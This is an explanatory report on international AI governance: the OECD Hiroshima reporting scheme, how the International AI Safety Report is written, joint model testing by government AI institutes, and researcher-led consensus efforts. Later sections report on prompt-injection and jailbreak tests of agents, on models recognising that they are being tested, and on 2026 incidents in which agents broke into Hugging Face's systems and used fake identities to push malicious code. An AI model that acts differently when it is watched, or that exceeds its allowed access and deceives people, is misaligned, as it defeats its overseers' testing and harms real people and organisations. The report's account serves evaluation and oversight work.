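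The OECD hasn't replied to these criticisms point by point. The nearest thing to a reply is its post on the first round, which was written in a personal capacity. The post acknowledges that comparability was limited, and says participants strongly opposed any ranking of reports because it could punish honesty and discourage others from joining. It asks readers to treat the reports as good-faith contributions. The OECD's disclaimers are blunter, and it has never presented the reports as proof that anyone complies with the code.

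The argument about honesty is a good one, because a ranking could place a company that admitted a weakness below one that hid the same weakness, and a voluntary scheme needs to keep its most candid participants. But the companies making the argument are the ones that would be ranked, and it is not a response to the complaint about verification. The OECD could check a few answers without ranking anybody. Under its rules, it can already request supporting information that it would not publish. If it did so for even a handful of reports, its next analysis would be much stronger evidence than the last.

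## How is the International AI Safety Report written?

Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report, whereas companies answer the Hiroshima questionnaire about themselves. The experts review research on what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it brings and how people can manage them. Governments nominate a panel that comments on drafts, but they don't approve the text. This lets the writers publish quickly, but it also makes it easy for governments to disown the report. The United States declined to back it in February 2026.

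### Who commissions it

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the countries present, the EU and the UN agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). As host, the UK commissioned Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the working rules in a short list of principles and procedures.

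The secretariat belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute. Under the rules, it advises the chair on whom to appoint, collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and suggests how to make the text suit policymakers. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat staff from the institute and five from Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio advises.

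In January 2025 the UK government (2025) said it had agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they chose a long-term international home for it. The institute was still running the secretariat a year later.

### From draft to publication

An edition goes through roughly these steps:

1. The chair settles the scope and appoints the writers. The 2026 team had more than 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers.
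2. The writers draft their sections, and outside specialists comment on the early drafts.
3. The team combines the sections and sends the draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society groups.
4. The writers and the chair consider the comments and use those they find appropriate.
5. The panel sees a near-final version. A member who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

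The last step comes from the 2024 rules. The government wrote those rules for the first report only and intended to review them before the next one. When it updated its web page on the panel in July 2025, it changed the membership list but recorded no change to the rules.

The 2024 rules give the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the writers' power slightly differently, stating that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content while the chair had "ultimate responsibility". The difference would matter only if the chair and most of the writers disagreed about a sentence, in which case the rules would let the chair decide.

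For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of the advisory panel, who could give only technical feedback. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists 31 members, more than half of whom worked for governments or international organisations. Audrey Plonk, who helped to present the Global Partnership's merger, represented the OECD, while Japan nominated Sony Group's chief technology officer.

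Limiting officials to technical feedback is hard, because an official who dislikes a sentence for political reasons can often find a technical objection to it. But the writers only have to consider the objection. Unlike IPCC authors, they don't have to answer each comment in writing, and the rules don't require anyone to publish the drafts or comments. Outsiders therefore can't tell who prompted which changes.

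### Discretion instead of line-by-line approval

The UK government said it had modelled its principles on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but it left out line-by-line approval by governments.

Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025 and released the report on 3 February 2026. They could publish this quickly because they didn't have to wait for the government comments and approval session that end the IPCC's process.

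The other advantage is that no government has a veto, and the 2026 edition was published without US support. The United States had a nominee on the panel in July 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer, but is missing from the 2026 list. Bengio confirmed that the country had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It may have objected to the content, or it may simply have been withdrawing from international commitments, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The Commerce Department didn't respond to a request for comment.

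The report did not need unanimous approval, so American officials could not delay it or bargain for softer wording by withholding theirs. It came out as planned, two weeks before India's AI summit. It also lost little American expertise, because researchers from Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon helped to write it and the main American developers reviewed it.

However, the government with the most influence over leading AI developers now has no connection to the findings. The governments that supported the report aren't committed to them either, since under its disclaimer the text doesn't necessarily represent their views, or even the chair's. A diplomat who cites a finding in a negotiation therefore can't point out that the other side already accepted it, as climate negotiators can with an IPCC summary.

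The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a middle option for the UN's panel, an advisory council that could amend the text by a two-thirds majority for each change. The council would aim for consensus on the whole report but could approve it by the same majority. This rule would prevent a single country from removing a sentence, as Saudi Arabia did in the IPCC case. But two-thirds of the council could still insert or delete a finding for political reasons, so the scientists would need the right to refuse a change, as IPCC authors have.

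### Sources, uncertainty and disagreement

AI research moves too fast for an assessment to rely on peer-reviewed journals alone. The 2024 rules allow other sources if they are high quality. The interim report's criteria for quality included whether a piece had been influential in the scientific community. This criterion helps keep out weak papers, but it also counts against new ones, which are often the most relevant but have had no time to become influential.

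Bengio and colleagues mark references from AI companies with an asterisk. For example, an asterisk marks OpenAI's own estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. At least one company reference, a 2023 OpenAI paper on governing AI agents, has no asterisk.

The International AI Safety Report expresses uncertainty mostly in ordinary language, without the IPCC's numerical likelihoods. Bengio and colleagues write that something is "plausible" or "remains unclear", and each section lists the gaps in the evidence. Readers may disagree about whether "plausible" means a 10% or a 60% chance. The report is more specific about AI capabilities in 2030, using scenarios from the OECD and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute.

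Where experts disagree, the writers describe the positions and try to explain why they differ. For example, some economists expect AI to have modest effects on total employment, while others expect large falls in jobs and wages. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two assumptions: whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. This is more useful to a finance ministry than an average of the forecasts, because officials can watch for evidence on each assumption.

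The contributors also disagree with one another. Knott's lecture slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*, quote the experts behind the first full report, who wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 wording is milder and describes contributors who "differ on some points".

The rules also forbid policy recommendations. On loss of control, for example, Bengio and colleagues explain that keeping AI out of critical systems may mean losing some of its benefits, while allowing it in may increase the risk, and they leave the choice to governments. But they also state that layering several safeguards makes risk management more robust, and IISD, a think tank that covers international negotiations, wrote that the report "recommends" this approach. Bengio and colleagues can reasonably reply that how well a safeguard works is a factual question and whether to require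 it is a political one, but most readers will still take the finding as advice.

### One claim, from the studies to the summary

The 2026 executive summary's sentence about jobs is a good test of how carefully the writers handle evidence. According to the summary, early evidence shows "no effect on overall employment" but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some AI-exposed occupations, "such as writing". This sentence is based on three groups of studies.

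| | What researchers studied | Wording in the chapter | Wording in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall employment | National data from Denmark and the United States | "No discernible relationship" with AI in one paragraph, "no effect" in a later one | "No effect" |
| Young workers | Employment in exposed US jobs, and hiring by exposed UK firms | Falling for younger workers, steady or rising for older workers in the US | Falling demand for early-career workers |
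| Writing | Freelance work on online platforms | Fewer jobs and lower earnings for writers | An example of an occupation where early-career workers are losing out |

Bengio and colleagues cite two studies for the "no discernible relationship" finding, including the American study of overall employment by Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab. A few pages later, they add a third study and describe the finding as "no effect". This is a stronger claim, because researchers may fail to discern an effect that is small, recent or hidden by poor data. Bengio and colleagues also warn that data on AI adoption are scarce and that most studies use a job's theoretical exposure to AI instead.

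Two separate studies, one by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen and the other by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, found that since ChatGPT's release, employment in American jobs exposed to AI had declined for younger workers but not for older ones. In the UK, Klein Teeselink found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff.

The evidence on writing work is about freelancers. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another team found a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation but a 24% rise in demand for machine learning programming. As the chapter reports them, neither finding is about early-career workers. The summary appears to merge freelancers with early-career workers.

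A minister who read only the summary would be broadly right to conclude that there has been little visible change overall and some trouble for junior workers, but would be too confident about the first point and have the wrong example for the second. These errors remained even though more than 100 experts contributed to the report. A line-by-line session might have caught them, though delegates look mainly for political problems.

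### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues organised the report around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

After a developer releases a model, people take months to adopt it. Effects such as lost jobs then take time to appear in national statistics, and researchers need more time to separate them from other changes in the economy. The developer has usually replaced the model by the time this evidence is available.

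Testing models before release should provide evidence sooner, but the results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold important information.

Some AI companies faced the dilemma in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Nobody had shown that the danger was real, but the companies could relax the safeguards later if it turned out to be small, so they risked relatively little by acting early.

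Models that anyone can download are a harder case, because nobody can recall one after its release. A government that waits for proof of harm may be too late to prevent it. Waiting too long can therefore be harder to correct than passing a bad rule, which a legislature can repeal, however slowly. The dilemma would be more manageable if the writers sorted decisions by how easily governments can reverse them, and they could do this without recommending any of them.

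The idea has spread to the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said in its preliminary report of July 2026 that policymakers need evidence but may get it too late to act. Xinhua's account mentions the danger of waiting but not the danger of acting too soon, so the idea sounds more like an argument for early regulation than it does in the 2026 safety report.

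### The editions so far

| Edition | Date | Contributors | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts | Few confident conclusions, because a scientific consensus was still forming |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts | Broad scope, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects |
| Key updates | Late 2025 | The report's writers | Short reports on major changes since January |
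| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 experts | Narrower scope, with forecasts and scenarios for 2030 |

The team added the key updates because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", as the writers said in an article quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

The second full report focuses on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. They had strong evidence for some harms, such as cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their attacks. The evidence for other harms was weaker. One clinical study found that doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working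 with it, but Bengio and colleagues call for more research before drawing firm conclusions about lost skills.

Safeguards had improved, but users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models.

The publicity around the report was less careful than the text. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could "reliably" complete some software tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), gave the figure as "multiple hours". Both can be true, because agents succeed at much longer tasks if an occasional success is enough, but the difference could confuse a journalist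 who read both documents. METR's headline figures, for example, are for tasks that a model completes half the time.

Either figure was soon out of date, as METR's measurements from May 2026 showed.

### How independent is it?

The report depends on the UK government, which commissioned it, holds the copyright and houses the secretariat. The section on loss of control also reproduces tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of how well two models performed tasks needed to copy themselves. There is no public sign that British officials changed a finding, and the rules leave the wording to the chair. But if the UK stopped paying for the secretariat, another country would have to take over or the report would end.

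The report also depends heavily on its chair, Yoshua Bengio, who campaigns on the subject he is assessing. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He does try to keep the two roles separate. When Transformer asked him about international agreements, he answered as a researcher and not as the report's chair. But he cannot put aside his convictions when he picks the writers and settles their disputes.

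The 2026 report gives some reassurance about Bengio's influence. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control, which is calmer than much of what Bengio says in public. The senior advisers also hold varied views, from Geoffrey Hinton, who shares many of Bengio's fears, to Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is much more sceptical of them. Less reassuringly, the writers list AI systems that make predictions but don't act on their own among the promising research directions. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, works on such systems. The idea is one of many and gets only a few lines, but the report would be more transparent if the writers mentioned the connection there.

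The reviewers are not fully separate from the writers either. The Alan Turing Institute, SaferAI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are all listed as reviewers, and each employs someone on the writing team. Eighteen companies also reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies know the technology best, but they also have the most to lose from a harsh assessment. Publishing the review comments, as the IPCC does, would let readers judge whether either group had too much influence.

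### Does it overstate or understate the risks?

The choice of scope matters more than any single sentence because it determines which risks governments hear about. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics in 2026. They said that independent analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other assessments, including the UN panel's, would cover the broader effects.

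This division of labour had support among researchers. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), many recommended continuing Bengio's report with a focus on the risks of advanced AI, while Pouget and Dennis wanted the UN panel to cover benefits as well as risks so that more countries would take part. But a minister who reads only the safety report could wrongly conclude that discrimination by AI systems no longer matters, because the report has stopped covering it.

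Some scientists think fears about advanced AI are exaggerated. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, dismisses the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and he isn't among the named contributors to the 2026 edition. There are few detailed published criticisms of the report itself, and few replies. Bengio and colleagues come closest to a reply in the introduction, where they admit that evidence for some risks comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

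Events in 2026 suggest that the report understated at least one of those risks. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to escape human control. Worrying behaviour, they wrote, had appeared mainly in laboratories, where the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught by researchers.

That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel published its analysis of the incident in September. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

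The incident doesn't strictly refute the February text, because Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and people did stop the agents. The UN panel's broader definition covers any situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Still, an official who relied on the February summary would have been badly prepared for the summer's events. Bengio and colleagues had warned that the relevant capabilities were improving and that tests could miss them, but those warnings were much less prominent than the statement that current systems lacked the capabilities.

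### Who uses it

Governments have helped to distribute the report. The UK asks panel members to promote the findings in their own countries. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page summarises the second edition and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. India's technology minister wrote a foreword. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* describes an event about the second edition at Daystar University in Kenya.

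Laws, budgets or licensing decisions that a government has traced to the report are much harder to find. This isn't strong evidence of failure, because an assessment's effect on a decision is hard to isolate, as the National Academies committee warned. The ban on recommendations also leaves governments with little to adopt. Lawmakers could copy the OECD's definition of AI into a statute, but a review of evidence has no equivalent sentence.

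If governments kept the report going, that would be a clearer sign that they value it. By early December 2026, no one had publicly announced a third edition or the international host that was supposed to take over the secretariat from the UK.

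## What do government AI institutes learn from testing models together?

The International AI Safety Report reviews other people's studies, while government AI institutes can test the models themselves. Their findings have a different kind of authority because a second laboratory can repeat a test and see whether it gets the same result. Ten governments have been testing models together since 2024. They have learned a lot about how easily tests go wrong but much less about how dangerous the models are, partly because the most sensitive testing takes place under separate agreements between individual institutes and companies.

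### The institutes and their Network

The UK set up its AI institute, UK AISI, in November 2023. Its stated mission is to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". The United States followed in February 2024 with an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members, unchanged since then, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. According to BABL AI's *Global Collaboration on AI Safety Launched with Inaugural Convening in San Francisco*, the members' founding statement called for risk assessments that are transparent, actionable and reproducible, and reproducibility proved the most difficult of these to achieve.

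The members changed the name from International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK government announced the change on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The stated reasons were the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the Network's coordinator.

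The official reasons for the new name don't mention dropping the word "safety", though MLex put this in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Two national institutes had already dropped the word. The UK's replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay, although no government has said so. It also fits the joint work, since the members had concentrated on testing methods from the start.

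They have run three joint exercises:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) |
| Who else took part | Other members discussed the results | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, Korea | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Unnamed, labelled A to F |
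| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks on leaks and fraud, 119 hacking puzzles |
| Languages | Fourteen, in one of the tests | Ten | Nine, for leaks and fraud |

The United States took part only in the first.

### Why the same test gave different scores

In autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school mathematics problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore initially measured 89.9% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

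The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how the scoring software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to a limit on how much text the model could produce while working. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British and American scores stayed 1.6 points apart, which is more than their margins of error can explain. This may be because the British team had apparently shown the model different worked examples beforehand.

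On a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the model scored 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other teams gave only basic ones, so there was no bug to fix this time. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what the model can do with skilled help.

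Differences this large matter a great deal if a government wants to attach consequences to a score. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on some dangerous skill, one laboratory's result would have triggered it and two would not.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise relied on native speakers of many languages, which no single institute has. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute put the 699 prompts to both models in each language, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then staff at the participating institutes did the same. Where the two disagreed, the staff's verdict counted.

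Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The models were worst at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

Many of the lessons concerned the testers. Literal translations left English names in non-English sentences, which made the prompts less realistic. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concluded that participants need to agree on scoring criteria beforehand and run their tests on common infrastructure.

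The results come from a single run in each language with few annotators, so a gap of a few points between two languages is weak evidence of a real difference. Vij and colleagues also did not disclose which model got which score. This makes it easier to discuss methods without embarrassing a company, but the scores can't help a buyer choose between the two models.

### Agents, leaks and fraud

The July 2025 exercise tested agents. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the Network published the results to accompany its meeting in Vancouver.

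UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how countries divided the work on one strand, which covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud. Singapore led the strand and ran the tests, and France and Kenya wrote new tasks and tools. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's scoring of the English answers. Those three, along with Canada, France and Kenya, also translated the material and scored the answers in their own languages.

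Each agent received 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools such as a GitHub search. There were three kinds of situation:

- The user asks for something harmful, and the agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something innocent, but a web page or message the agent reads contains hidden malicious instructions, which it should ignore.
- Everything is innocent, and the agent should simply do the job.

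Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and Model B about 23%. Their best results in a single language were 57% and 35%. In the conversational tests of February 2025, some categories had reached about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that safeguards that work in a chat may not protect an agent that can send emails or move money.

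Harmful actions lowered the pass rate, but so did failures on innocent tasks, and in English agents failed about 30% of those. Model A's pass rate of 46% therefore doesn't mean that it did something harmful more than half the time. For this reason, the French participants argued that a single pass rate across all three situations is extremely hard to interpret.

The Canadian team found that when a user's request was innocent, the agents, especially Model B, were harder to attack through hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The team doesn't think this shows better safeguards. The agents often couldn't use the translated tools and left many harmful tasks half finished, which a government wouldn't see from the pass rate alone. If that explains the result, agents will become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it, unless developers also strengthen the safeguards.

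AI judges were not a reliable substitute for people either. The two judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, and both were more lenient than people for most languages. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as innocent. Their error rates were about as large as the gap between Model A and Model B, so a laboratory that used only AI judges could easily rank two similar models in the wrong order.

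### The hacking puzzles

The cybersecurity strand was about how much the test settings affect the score. UK AISI led it and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia. Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the results. The tests used two public sets of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which an AI agent finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or decoding a file. Intercode has 79 puzzles and Cybench has 40 much harder ones. The American institute didn't take part, but the participants used its version of Cybench.

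Models E and F, both open models, tried each puzzle ten times. They could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The three teams then changed one setting at a time:

| What the teams changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | Model E solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench; Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | Higher settings hurt Model E but barely affected Model F |
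| Token limit, doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Extra instructions to reason step by step | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect, because the agents mostly found workarounds |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |

UK AISI's summary gets the temperature result backwards, naming Model F as the one that got worse. Its advice to find suitable settings for each model before the full test still holds.

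Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same with 39. A laboratory that tried each puzzle only once could therefore get a noticeably different list of solved puzzles if it repeated the test.

Some failures were mostly due to faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake ruined four of ten attempts. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, so both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The search was crude, and a more capable agent might have found a way around many of the faults. But such faults tend to make models look less capable than they are, and in a safety test that is more dangerous than making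 them look more capable.

### What the members agreed to standardise

Members wrote down their common ground in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several of the eight points match problems from the exercises:

- Decide what a test is for before running it, and record this in the results.
- Describe methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
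- Give estimates of uncertainty.
- Check results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- Consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

More detailed guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) settles the disagreement over the 2024 reading test. Evaluators should always score answers using the same criteria and graders. They may vary the prompts between models to find the best each one can do, but they should document every change and its effect. They should also check a sample of automatic scores against human judgements.

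The guidance is meant for outside evaluators, many of them private, who use existing tests. It doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. These areas matter most for the risks governments fear. G7 ministers looked to the Network in October for technical work on frontier AI, but its agreed methods don't yet cover the agents that caused most of the year's alarm.

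UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will focus particularly on agents. Singapore, Canada and France have each published a paper on a question the group left open. But there is no public sign of a fourth joint exercise since the third in July 2025. The Network has spent 2026 writing about methods, while agents have changed a great deal.

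The United States has had more influence over the written guidance than over the testing. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that produced the February consensus, and the July guidance builds on a draft by NIST. American officials can therefore shape the international method without committing staff to the joint tests.

### Who decides which models the institutes can test

The Network's exercises used models that were already public, as far as anyone has disclosed, but an institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their models before and after release, though the agreements weren't legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The UK has similar arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

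This access can be valuable. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that British testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. None of the joint exercises has produced a similar result. But the UK institute can't order a company to do anything, so the fixes depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

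Access also depends on the American government. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities considered them secure. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed its position in October after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes the original instruction as a request, which makes Anthropic's compliance more striking. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing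 Trump Policy*.

Other governments negotiate their own terms. Singapore signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 14 October that covers technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* also notes that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund is one of Anthropic's major backers. The state therefore has a financial interest in a company whose products it tests, so it would help if its institute published results in enough detail for others to check.

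Full publication isn't always sensible, however, because some details of a test could help an attacker or leak into the training data of future models. UK AISI summarises a paper in which Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold details such as successful jailbreaks and test questions on chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders then have to trust the institute on the most serious risks, where repeating the test would be most useful.

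Most governments have no AI institute. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as having set one up since the Network began, but none has joined the Network. Kenya is the only African member. Countries without an institute can use the published methods, but they must rely on other governments or companies for findings about unreleased models.

### What two countries can do that ten can't

Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, the day after Narayan announced that British access was back. The partnership dates from May 2024 and links the two countries' institutes. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the governments will regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do, work on compatible security standards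 and share lessons on protecting their societies.

The two governments will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Five of the Network's national members (France, Japan, Kenya, Korea and Singapore) are outside that alliance, as is the EU, so circulating a secret finding among all the Network's members would be much harder. However, fewer people can check a finding shared through the smaller arrangement. The two governments also promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the most useful steps in the agreement.

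### Models that detect a test

Bengio and colleagues warned in the International AI Safety Report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and the July 2025 exercise produced small examples of this. One task required an agent to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number. The agent complied, but described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. The participants counted at least two such cases for Model A in English and five for Model B.

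These numbers are small, and the agents carried out the harmful task anyway, so the main effect here was to make the results harder to interpret. A more capable model might refuse in an obvious test but comply in real use, leading the institute to report it as safer than it is. The participants recommended more realistic tasks and tools to reduce this risk.

More realistic tests can also do more damage. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, according to The Indian Express, an agent created fake online identities to get a person to approve running malicious code on a live website. Narayan said that the actions had failed and that the institute had stopped them quickly, but the institute itself described "sustained, potentially harmful activity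 directed at real people and organisations". The Network's July guidance leaves the design of sealed test environments to other publications.

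## What can researchers organise without governments?

Researchers outside government have done some things that official bodies find difficult. They have persuaded prominent scientists from China and the West to sign the same warnings. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has publicly told a leading developer that one of its safety arguments did not hold up. But most of this work depends on an invitation that a host, a sponsor or the company under review can withdraw.

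### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Singapore's government hosted the meeting, and two officials from its Infocomm Media Development Authority coordinated the writing with three researchers. But no government had to approve the result, and the contributors took part as individuals.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe how they reached a text:

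1. A planning committee of eight academics wrote a consultation draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from universities, companies and government institutes.
2. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending.
3. The writers revised it several times, after comments in writing and in person.
4. They kept the points on which they found "broad consensus".

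Song and colleagues mention no vote and do not define "broad consensus", so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone supported a given priority or just a comfortable majority.

A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This mix is unusual because Chinese organisations are outside both the Hiroshima reporting framework and the Network. However, neither edition identifies a contributor from the American government's institute.

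The first edition grouped research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The second added a fourth, societal resilience, because incidents in the intervening year had convinced the contributors that prevention alone was failing. This area covers work such as patching critical software faster and screening commercial DNA orders. The first edition had covered it in a short passage at the end of the chapter on control.

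The second edition also has a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles. One is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and another is that people must be able to interrupt it. Some of the principles are things the industry already does, because the report draws on what leading developers told the organisers about their own practices. Others, especially those for groups of interacting agents, are still research problems.

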